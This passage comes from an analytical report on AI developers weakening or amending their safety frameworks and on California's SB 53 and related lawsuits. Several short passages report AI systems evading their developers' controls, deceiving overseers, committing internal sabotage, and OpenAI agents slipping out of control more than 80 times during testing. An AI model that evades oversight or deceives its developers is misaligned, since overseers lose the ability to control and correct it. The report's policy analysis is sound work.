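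Since January 2026, it has become harder to tell why a large developer publishes an overdue document. It may be responding to a watchdog, to California's attorney general, or to a lawyer's concern that the watchdog's complaint could lead to action by the attorney general. The effect of outside advocacy would be easier to isolate by studying promises that no law covers, or developers too small for SB 53 to apply to them.

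The Belfer Center study compared AI evaluation with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, correcting problems and checking the corrections. If developers had to respond publicly to each serious finding, researchers would no longer have to guess whether a silent developer had fixed the problem.

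## When developers change the promise instead of the practice

The targets in Keck and Sikkink's main cases could not rewrite the promises that critics quoted at them. The Soviet Union couldn't amend the Helsinki Final Act alone, and the World Health Organization's members controlled the code that Nestlé had agreed to follow. But an AI developer can replace an inconvenient clause in its safety framework, so that its promise matches its practice again without any change in the practice.

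### The cost of amending

In the earlier model, a company compares C, the cost of closing a gap, with p × L, the loss it can expect if it leaves the gap open. A developer that writes its own rules has a third option, which is to amend the promise at cost A. Drafting a new version and getting the board to approve it costs little, so A is mostly the damage from the criticism that follows and whatever the company loses because staff, customers and officials trust its word less. A company that cares only about money will choose the option with the lowest cost.

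The table uses the same invented figures as before and supposes that amending costs $5 million.

| Promise | Keep it (C) | Break it (p × L) | Amend it (A) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | $1 million | $20 million | $5 million | Keep it |
| Delay a model until its safeguards are ready | $500 million | $20 million | $5 million | Amend it |

Better monitoring alone wouldn't make the company delay the model. Suppose that amending the promise would cost $30 million and being caught breaking it would cost $40 million. With an even chance of exposure, the company would break the promise quietly, because the expected loss of $20 million is less than the cost of amending. If watchdogs made exposure certain, the expected loss would rise to $40 million and the company would amend instead. The public would at least know that the promise had changed, but the model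 would still come out on schedule. To make the company wait, critics would have to push both the expected loss from a quiet breach and the cost of amending above $500 million, the cost of waiting.

A company that amends a rule just after being caught breaking it looks guilty, so it has reason to amend before the rule applies. One amendment also covers every later model, whereas delaying models would bring a separate loss each time.

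### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In an update for the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated its rule without mentioning other companies. It could deploy a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if it rated that risk "high" or lower.

Two months later, OpenAI added a section to its framework on marginal risk, meaning the danger that one company's model adds to the danger others already pose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework itself requires OpenAI to confirm the change in risk, announce its adjustment, and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival and share information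 to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a reckless rival would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can get help with a weapon from another company's model, blocking the same request in ChatGPT prevents less harm. The conditions are also stricter than the one-line summary suggests, but the least careful company still sets the minimum. If OpenAI's precautions rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition. Several companies could each decide that their own small addition to the danger didn't matter.

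Rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't have to announce that a rival's carelessness led the group to accept weaker safeguards.

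Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new clause, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

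Yet the same rewrite improved other parts of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better", though still "totally inadequate". The old version had one sentence on alignment, but the new one covers the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while OpenAI is using it internally. OpenAI also kept a requirement to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Sixteen months later, that requirement probably contributed to OpenAI's pause over Astra.

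### Anthropic's security standard

Until 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard to stop people stealing a model's weights, because a thief could run the model without Anthropic's protections.

In the March 2025 version, Anthropic said it would guard against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In the next version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic promised to guard only against "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

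The footnote defines a basic insider as someone without access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has that access or can request it for a limited time. "Sophisticated" usually describes skill, but under this definition even an unskilled employee with the right permissions counts as sophisticated. The standard therefore stopped covering the employees best placed to steal the weights.

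Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic said it had anticipated that it might need ASL-3 for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also said it was applying the standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure that the model required it.

Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" and explained it in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worried mainly that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. Only a few employees might be able to steal the weights. For automated research, the danger was that an AI system would carry out sabotage from inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

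Critics replied that one thief can supply many users if the stolen weights spread, and that competitors have commercial reasons to want them. Hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against its own staff may not be secure against organised criminals, whom the standard still covered. Critics also didn't know how many employees could request access. If only a few could, the change was fairly minor, as Anthropic claimed, but if most technical staff could, it greatly reduced security.

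The timing led some to suspect that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. No public evidence shows whether they were right. Anthropic may have complied throughout, since its policy allowed temporary measures such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. An outsider can easily compare the two footnotes, but would need an audit of Anthropic's systems as they were on 13 May to know why the company changed the wording.

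### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the largest amendment to its safety framework on 24 February 2026. The previous version opened with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If a model in training needed the ASL-3 security standard and the standard wasn't ready, Anthropic said, "we will pause training". If temporary protections also failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.

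In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept a duty to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors.

The old promise also had an exception, so critics who call it unconditional overstate it. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

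Anthropic reversed the default that applies when it is in doubt. Before the change, it had to hold back unless it had reason to think a rival was being reckless. Now it may go ahead unless it has good evidence that one of the two situations involving competitors applies.

Anthropic gave several reasons besides the danger of leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low but didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

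Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later were also more than a single company could achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the highest security level in the report, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

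Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises to publish regular Risk Reports, get outside review of some of them, and publish a roadmap of safety goals. It must also disclose where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. If a competitor develops a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. These promises give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but less assurance about what Anthropic will do with a dangerous model.

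Two of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause are weaker than they look. Under the old policy, if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so ambiguous test results made the rule apply sooner rather than making it unworkable. Anthropic complained that ambiguous results were unpersuasive to others, which is a good reason to change its advocacy but not obviously a reason to drop the pause. Anthropic also cited a level of security as impossible, but for automated research, the most demanding threshold, its new recommendations suggest security roughly at RAND's SL4, one level lower. The example has some relevance because the old policy had warned that even stronger security might prove necessary, but it makes the problem look harder than Anthropic's own recommendations do.

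Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross that threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than the company would like. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept only the higher threshold for automated research, added a threshold for sabotage that covers part of the same danger, and acknowledged that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

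The difference between the two policies began to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. The old policy would have required, for a comparable acceleration, at least enough security to stop governments from stealing the model's weights. The current policy commits Anthropic to ambitious research into that kind of security. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the older requirement.

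### The critics' case

Many people had understood the old policy as a binding commitment that would stop Anthropic from giving in to commercial temptation later, and some employees had described it that way to sceptics. Critics said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment, and that a promise doesn't bind a company that can cancel it once it becomes expensive.

Defenders of the rewrite answered that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and had warned in writing that it might relax its safeguards if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. They thought nobody should expect the first attempt at a new kind of rule to survive intact. Critics had expected Anthropic to adjust the details, but not to remove the basic structure, which required a pause if a model had a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards.

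The defenders are right about what the text allowed, but the May 2025 version puts the promise in the first paragraph and the exception in a footnote on page 13. Readers who took the promise at face value were reading it as Anthropic had presented it.

The most prominent criticism came on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the unilateral pause. According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

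Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. These groups disagree about what Anthropic should do, but they could agree that its conduct didn't match its words. This is the advantage Keck and Sikkink saw in accountability politics. It is also a limitation, because the coalition would be divided over how Anthropic should resolve the inconsistency. The accelerationists might be content if the company stopped issuing warnings.

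Anthropic had already answered the charge in its February policy, arguing that responsible developers who stop alone lose their ability to do safety research. That argument is a better reason to keep up with rivals than to get ahead of them, and Anthropic implicitly accepts this by promising to delay if it is clearly in the lead. Dario Amodei announced the pause in new releases twelve days after the statement, but the timing alone can't show whether the critics influenced him.

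### What amending has cost Anthropic

Any harm to Anthropic from the February rewrite is hard to find. Within days, the Pentagon dispute had drawn consumers to Claude, and those who noticed both events evidently cared more about the dispute. Anthropic still came first in the summer's AI Safety Index, and investors bought its shares eagerly in November. The Future of Life Institute did report that OpenAI now led on risk assessment, but attributed this to OpenAI's broader tests and work with outside testers.

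Trust among employees may matter more, but outsiders can hardly measure it. When an employee named Coxon left Anthropic over safety concerns in September 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found the departure especially striking because responsible development was so central to the company's identity. A developer without that reputation would have attracted less attention. However, nothing connects the resignation to the rewrite, and nobody can count the researchers who decided not to apply.

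Developers also seem to lose less by retreating from a promise when several do it together. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. After all four had done so, a customer who objected couldn't punish one of them by switching to another. A developer considering an amendment may therefore do best to wait for a competitor to go first.

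None of these measures isolates the effect of the rewrite, and the loss may come later, if officials give less weight to Anthropic's next promise. But A can deter a company from amending only if it is large and visible enough to influence the decision beforehand, and nothing in Anthropic's experience since February would discourage another developer from doing the same.

### Whether criticism discourages promises

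Anthropic's defenders can also object to the November statement's choice of target. It singled out Anthropic, which had made some of the most detailed safety promises in the industry, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had promised far less, escaped criticism. Among clothing companies, activists similarly campaigned against Liz Claiborne and ignored Tultex. If critics punish whoever promised most, other developers may learn to promise less or to word their promises too vaguely to be held to them.

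The non-binding goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap resemble what such a lesson would produce. Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it fell short. But the company had another motive for making them non-binding. It wanted goals ambitious enough to push its staff, and it found such goals hard to guarantee.

But Mistral came last in the institute's index and Anthropic first, so at least one prominent critic marks developers down more for silence than for broken or weakened promises. Developers also copy one another's promises. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's.

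Exceptions can spread in the same way. By May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival was careless. If Anthropic can drop its commitment to pause without any penalty, its competitors will find it easier to drop theirs. Critics who stayed silent to avoid discouraging promises would encourage companies to drop them. They would also make the remaining promises less informative, because when A is close to zero, outsiders can learn from a promise only what the company finds convenient at the moment.

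Critics can reduce the discouragement without giving up the criticism by reporting which promises a company has kept as well as which it has withdrawn, and by naming the competitors that never made the promise. The November statement addressed only Anthropic. That made the message clear but gave other developers little reason to think that more promises would have earned them credit. Researchers can't yet test whether those developers concluded that more promises would earn them none, because only a few weeks have passed and new laws are also changing what developers put in their frameworks.

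### Telling a correction from a retreat

Developers sometimes have good reason to drop a rule. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In October 2024, the company openly admitted that it had fallen short in one area, where it hadn't designed its tests to establish that margin because existing techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic dropped the requirement. More money or a longer delay wouldn't have solved the problem with the methods of the time.

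Anthropic's decision at the same time to test models every six months instead of every three is harder to judge. The company said the shorter interval had forced its teams to rush. That is plausible, but it could have kept the shorter interval and hired more testers.

A company that says it is correcting a rule should therefore first show that it tried to follow the rule and couldn't, or that following it did harm. The new text should protect people against the same danger in another way. The change is more suspect if the old rule was about to hold back a particular model. The table applies these tests to the three amendments.

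| Test | OpenAI's clause about rivals | Anthropic's change on insiders | Anthropic's dropped pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the old rule failed in practice? | No, OpenAI was preparing for a possible future case | Anthropic argued only that the rule was stricter than necessary | Partly: tests were ambiguous, but the old rule allowed for that |
| How soon might the old rule have caused difficulty? | OpenAI expected models with severe risks soon | Eight days later | One threshold was already hard to rule out |
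| Does the new text cover the same danger? | Yes, if OpenAI honours its conditions | Not theft by staff with access to the weights | It requires more disclosure but rarely a delay |
| Most likely reading | A precaution with a loophole | A retreat, unless unpublished evidence shows otherwise | Part correction, but mostly retreat |

Smaller amendments need checking as well. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. In the version in force since July, it promises to share them with at least 200 employees. This could be a clarification, since a specific number is easier to verify. It could also mean that far fewer people can notice when a public report leaves out something important, and Anthropic had given catching such omissions as one purpose of sharing the reports.

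A developer that wants people to believe an amendment is a correction could publish the draft some weeks before it takes effect and keep the old rule for models already in training. It could also prove that it was complying with the old rule at the time of the change. Anthropic has already committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of its compliance with its policy's main procedures. It could ask the reviewers to check also whether it was complying on the day before each amendment, and to include security in the review. In May 2025, this would have shown whether Anthropic was meeting its old security standard on insiders before it adopted the easier one.

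## When a published framework becomes legally enforceable

A developer can still amend its safety framework whenever it likes, but since 1 January 2026 California has been able to penalise it for breaking the version in force. SB 53, which advocates helped to write, gave the state this power. An analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source, meaning its sponsors.

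### What SB 53 requires

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

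A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must also publish a report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

These rules would have weakened Google's 2025 excuse that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental", because the duty applies once a developer makes a model available for others to use. The rules make an exception for giving a model to someone mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and a company might try to stretch that exception to cover a public trial.

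A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's or user's control.

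A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It could therefore relax a rule and release a model under the relaxed rule before publishing either. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers from making them about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The first ban isn't limited to the framework, so a developer could break it with a blog post or a voluntary policy.

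Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The Midas Project can accuse a developer of breaking the law, but it has to persuade the attorney general to act, much as Orlov's group in Moscow had to persuade foreign governments.

The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a developer left four required assessments out of each of its reports on three models, a court might count three violations or twelve, for a maximum penalty of $3 million or $12 million. Either amount would be small for OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was valued at $730 billion. In the earlier invented example, delaying a model cost $500 million and being caught breaking the promise cost $40 million, so an extra $1 million wouldn't change the decision. The penalty is more likely to matter for promises that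 cost little to keep, such as publishing a report.

SB 53 may do more by improving the evidence. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers can't punish staff who assess or manage the gravest risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give those staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The summaries and staff reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. But officials can now learn about models that outsiders can't test. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce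 the state's AI laws.

### The freedom to set a low standard

A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them.

A developer that promises to run ten named tests before every release, and then runs nine, has broken the law. One that promises "appropriate evaluations" and runs a single test probably hasn't, although it has done far less to find out whether its model is dangerous. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

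*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, explains that legislators left the standard open because companies hold much of the technical knowledge and rules written too early could lock in bad policy. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The guide says California still has to decide how much detail a framework needs. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

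That is a good argument against having legislators specify safety tests in 2025, but it doesn't justify letting a company satisfy the law indefinitely with a framework that rules out almost nothing.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made the most detailed public allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year, mainly by not publishing assessments that OpenAI's own framework called for.

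OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework*, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It published this second document on 28 May to explain how its practices meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It uses tiers from 1 to 3 to describe how dangerous a model's capabilities are.

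OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't assign any of them a tier in any category, and that their system cards don't mention the tiers. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework. It told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53, that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations.

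OpenAI promised less than the allegation implies. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It didn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model, so it could argue that it did the review and had no duty to publish the result.

Under SB 53, the critics have a better argument if they focus on whether OpenAI assessed Astra's risks and published a summary, rather than on the lack of a number. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, among other risks. If it did this for Astra under the framework, the law required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework.

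OpenAI's best reply is that it published the substance of a loss-of-control assessment under another heading. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which OpenAI expanded six days after release to explain the limits of its tests. The law doesn't dictate headings, so a court would have to decide whether tests of how a model behaves amount to an assessment of the risk that people will lose control of it.

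The complaint is stronger for some categories than for others.

| Category | Tiers in the framework | What OpenAI could cite for Astra | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | A Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework, which closely matches Tier 3 | Weak, since little is missing except the label |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Its assessment of biological and chemical capabilities | Fairly weak, though radiological and nuclear risks need a separate answer |
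| Loss of control | Three, which OpenAI calls mostly "exploratory" | The section on alignment | Strongest, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no such assessment |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Its plan to rely on monitoring after release | Weak, because there is no tier to assign |

OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing a short table that converts one framework's ratings into the other's. Perhaps it hasn't because converting the ratings for loss of control would require a judgement that critics could attack.

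No court has ruled on the allegation. After the Midas Project made its earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, a spokesperson for the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. A watchdog can therefore make a detailed legal complaint and never learn whether it led to an investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials moved much faster after an accident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and two weeks later several state attorneys general wrote to the company. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), accused it of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative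 Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta sued the company on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

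The court has not ruled on any of these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta's complaint, however, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

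The complaint's title page cites two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the other law lets officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that endangers or obstructs a community. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another statute.

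The older laws suit the case better in some ways. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it defines the term narrowly. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage probably counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed catastrophic risk had materially increased. The best-known safety failure of 2026 may not have met that definition.

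Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can also be much larger. The limit is $2,500 per violation, but courts may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and a similar one on false advertising, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A penalty that size would be hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation, though still less than the hypothetical $500 million cost of delaying a model.

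Bonta's nuisance claim is about danger, and he could have made it against a company that had never promised anything. His deception claim depends on OpenAI's public assurances, which let him argue that the company had misled people as well as endangered them. With that claim he is practicing accountability politics, holding an organization to its public statements as Keck and Sikkink's activists did, except that he can demand documents and ask a judge for an order.

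His investigation has already added to the public record. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no watchdog had produced. OpenAI may dispute the complaint's description of the incidents, but it had to give some answer to a subpoena, whereas it can ignore a question from the Midas Project.

The incident gave officials an identifiable victim and a short account of what went wrong, both of which complaints about documents had lacked. It also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. In August, the company asked California to strengthen the statute, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI presented the request as a way to raise safety standards across the industry (Fortune, 2026). A rule for everyone would also make its rivals pay for precautions that OpenAI was already taking,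 so the request is consistent with both public spirit and self-interest.

### The non-profits' suit and the Federal Trade Commission

Four advocacy non-profits filed the other November lawsuit themselves, against five AI developers. They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law and want an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct they object to. No court has ruled on their claims either.

Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the attorney general. They can't collect civil penalties under this law, and since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. A non-profit may be able to meet that test, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. But the plaintiffs also have to persuade a judge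 that building advanced AI is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. If a company has openly warned of catastrophe, its warnings help them prove the danger but make it harder to show that the company deceived anyone about it.

Campaigners might one day use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce safety frameworks. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties, but in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) the California Supreme Court let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that gave them no right to sue. If judges applied the same reasoning to SB 53, a non-profit with standing could seek an injunction against a developer that ignored its own framework. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

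The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims by almost any company. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the commission to investigate OpenAI and block further releases of its GPT models. That July, news organisations reported that the commission was investigating whether OpenAI had harmed people through false statements by ChatGPT or poor data security. The timing suggests that advocacy may have helped prompt the investigation, though the commission had its own reasons to examine such a widely used product.

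In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots after reports of harm to teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test for such harm, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. This shows that the commission can demand internal records that no campaigner could obtain, although the inquiry did not begin with a safety framework.

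### The agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

Advocates had more direct success in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over what the non-profit did with its charitable assets. Coalitions of charities and former employees urged the attorneys general to use that power. In May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

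Companies seldom credit outsiders with changing a decision, so this is better evidence of influence than most. It also closely fits Keck and Sikkink's account of leverage, because the advocates had an argument and the officials controlled the permission OpenAI needed to restructure.

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company. The foundation's safety committee kept the authority to require safeguards or halt a model's release. If the committee uses that power, it is stronger than anything in SB 53.

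A year later, critics graded the results in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The agreement had required OpenAI to add one director to the foundation's board who didn't also sit on the company's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of eleven. The critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent", and suspected that it had timed the appointment to calm the outcry over Hugging Face.

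They may be right about the date, but the agreement called for one director and OpenAI appointed one. It is reasonable to object to a board on which nine of eleven members also serve the for-profit company, though that objection is more to the terms the attorneys general accepted than to OpenAI's compliance with them.

### New York, Europe and federal pre-emption

Other governments have adopted similar rules. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring laws in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, and a company can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets them. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if it was trained with more than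 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Rules in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
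| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European penalty is large enough to affect an expensive decision. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion. A fine of three per cent of that would be $600 million, more than the hypothetical cost of delaying a model. The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the Act but not for departing from the code alone, since a company may show that it complied with the Act in another way.

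The code also has stricter requirements for content. Signatories must address four named risks, the same four as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and must give the AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. OpenAI describes its published document as a summary of the one it prepared for Europe. European officials can therefore check a developer's conduct against a text that American campaigners haven't seen.

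Congress or the courts could void the American laws. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, meaning that Congress has overridden the states on the subject. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt the state laws. Gallagher points out that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

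SB 53 was still in force in November, when Ziosi and her co-authors published their guide to implementing it. Trump has preferred voluntary agreements, such as the September accord, to federal legislation, so a federal law is less likely to replace SB 53 soon. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and accountability. That could mean raising every state to one high standard or replacing all state standards with a low one, and campaigners would need to know which before supporting it.

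Federal pre-emption might not affect Bonta's case. The Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business, so a federal statute that overrode only state laws about AI would leave them in force. A developer's published promises could then still support a deception claim, but no one could require the developer to publish any.

### Whether liability makes frameworks vaguer

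If a company can be sued for breaking a precise promise, its lawyers will advise it to make vague ones. Anthropic's conduct seems to support this worry. According to Gallagher, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed outside the law's duty to comply, even though Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

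OpenAI made a similar division in May. Its two frameworks define the most dangerous cyber capabilities in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development, a requirement that probably contributed to the August pause. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated under SB 53, lists no particular safeguards for Tier 3. It contains a general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI decides is "acceptable".

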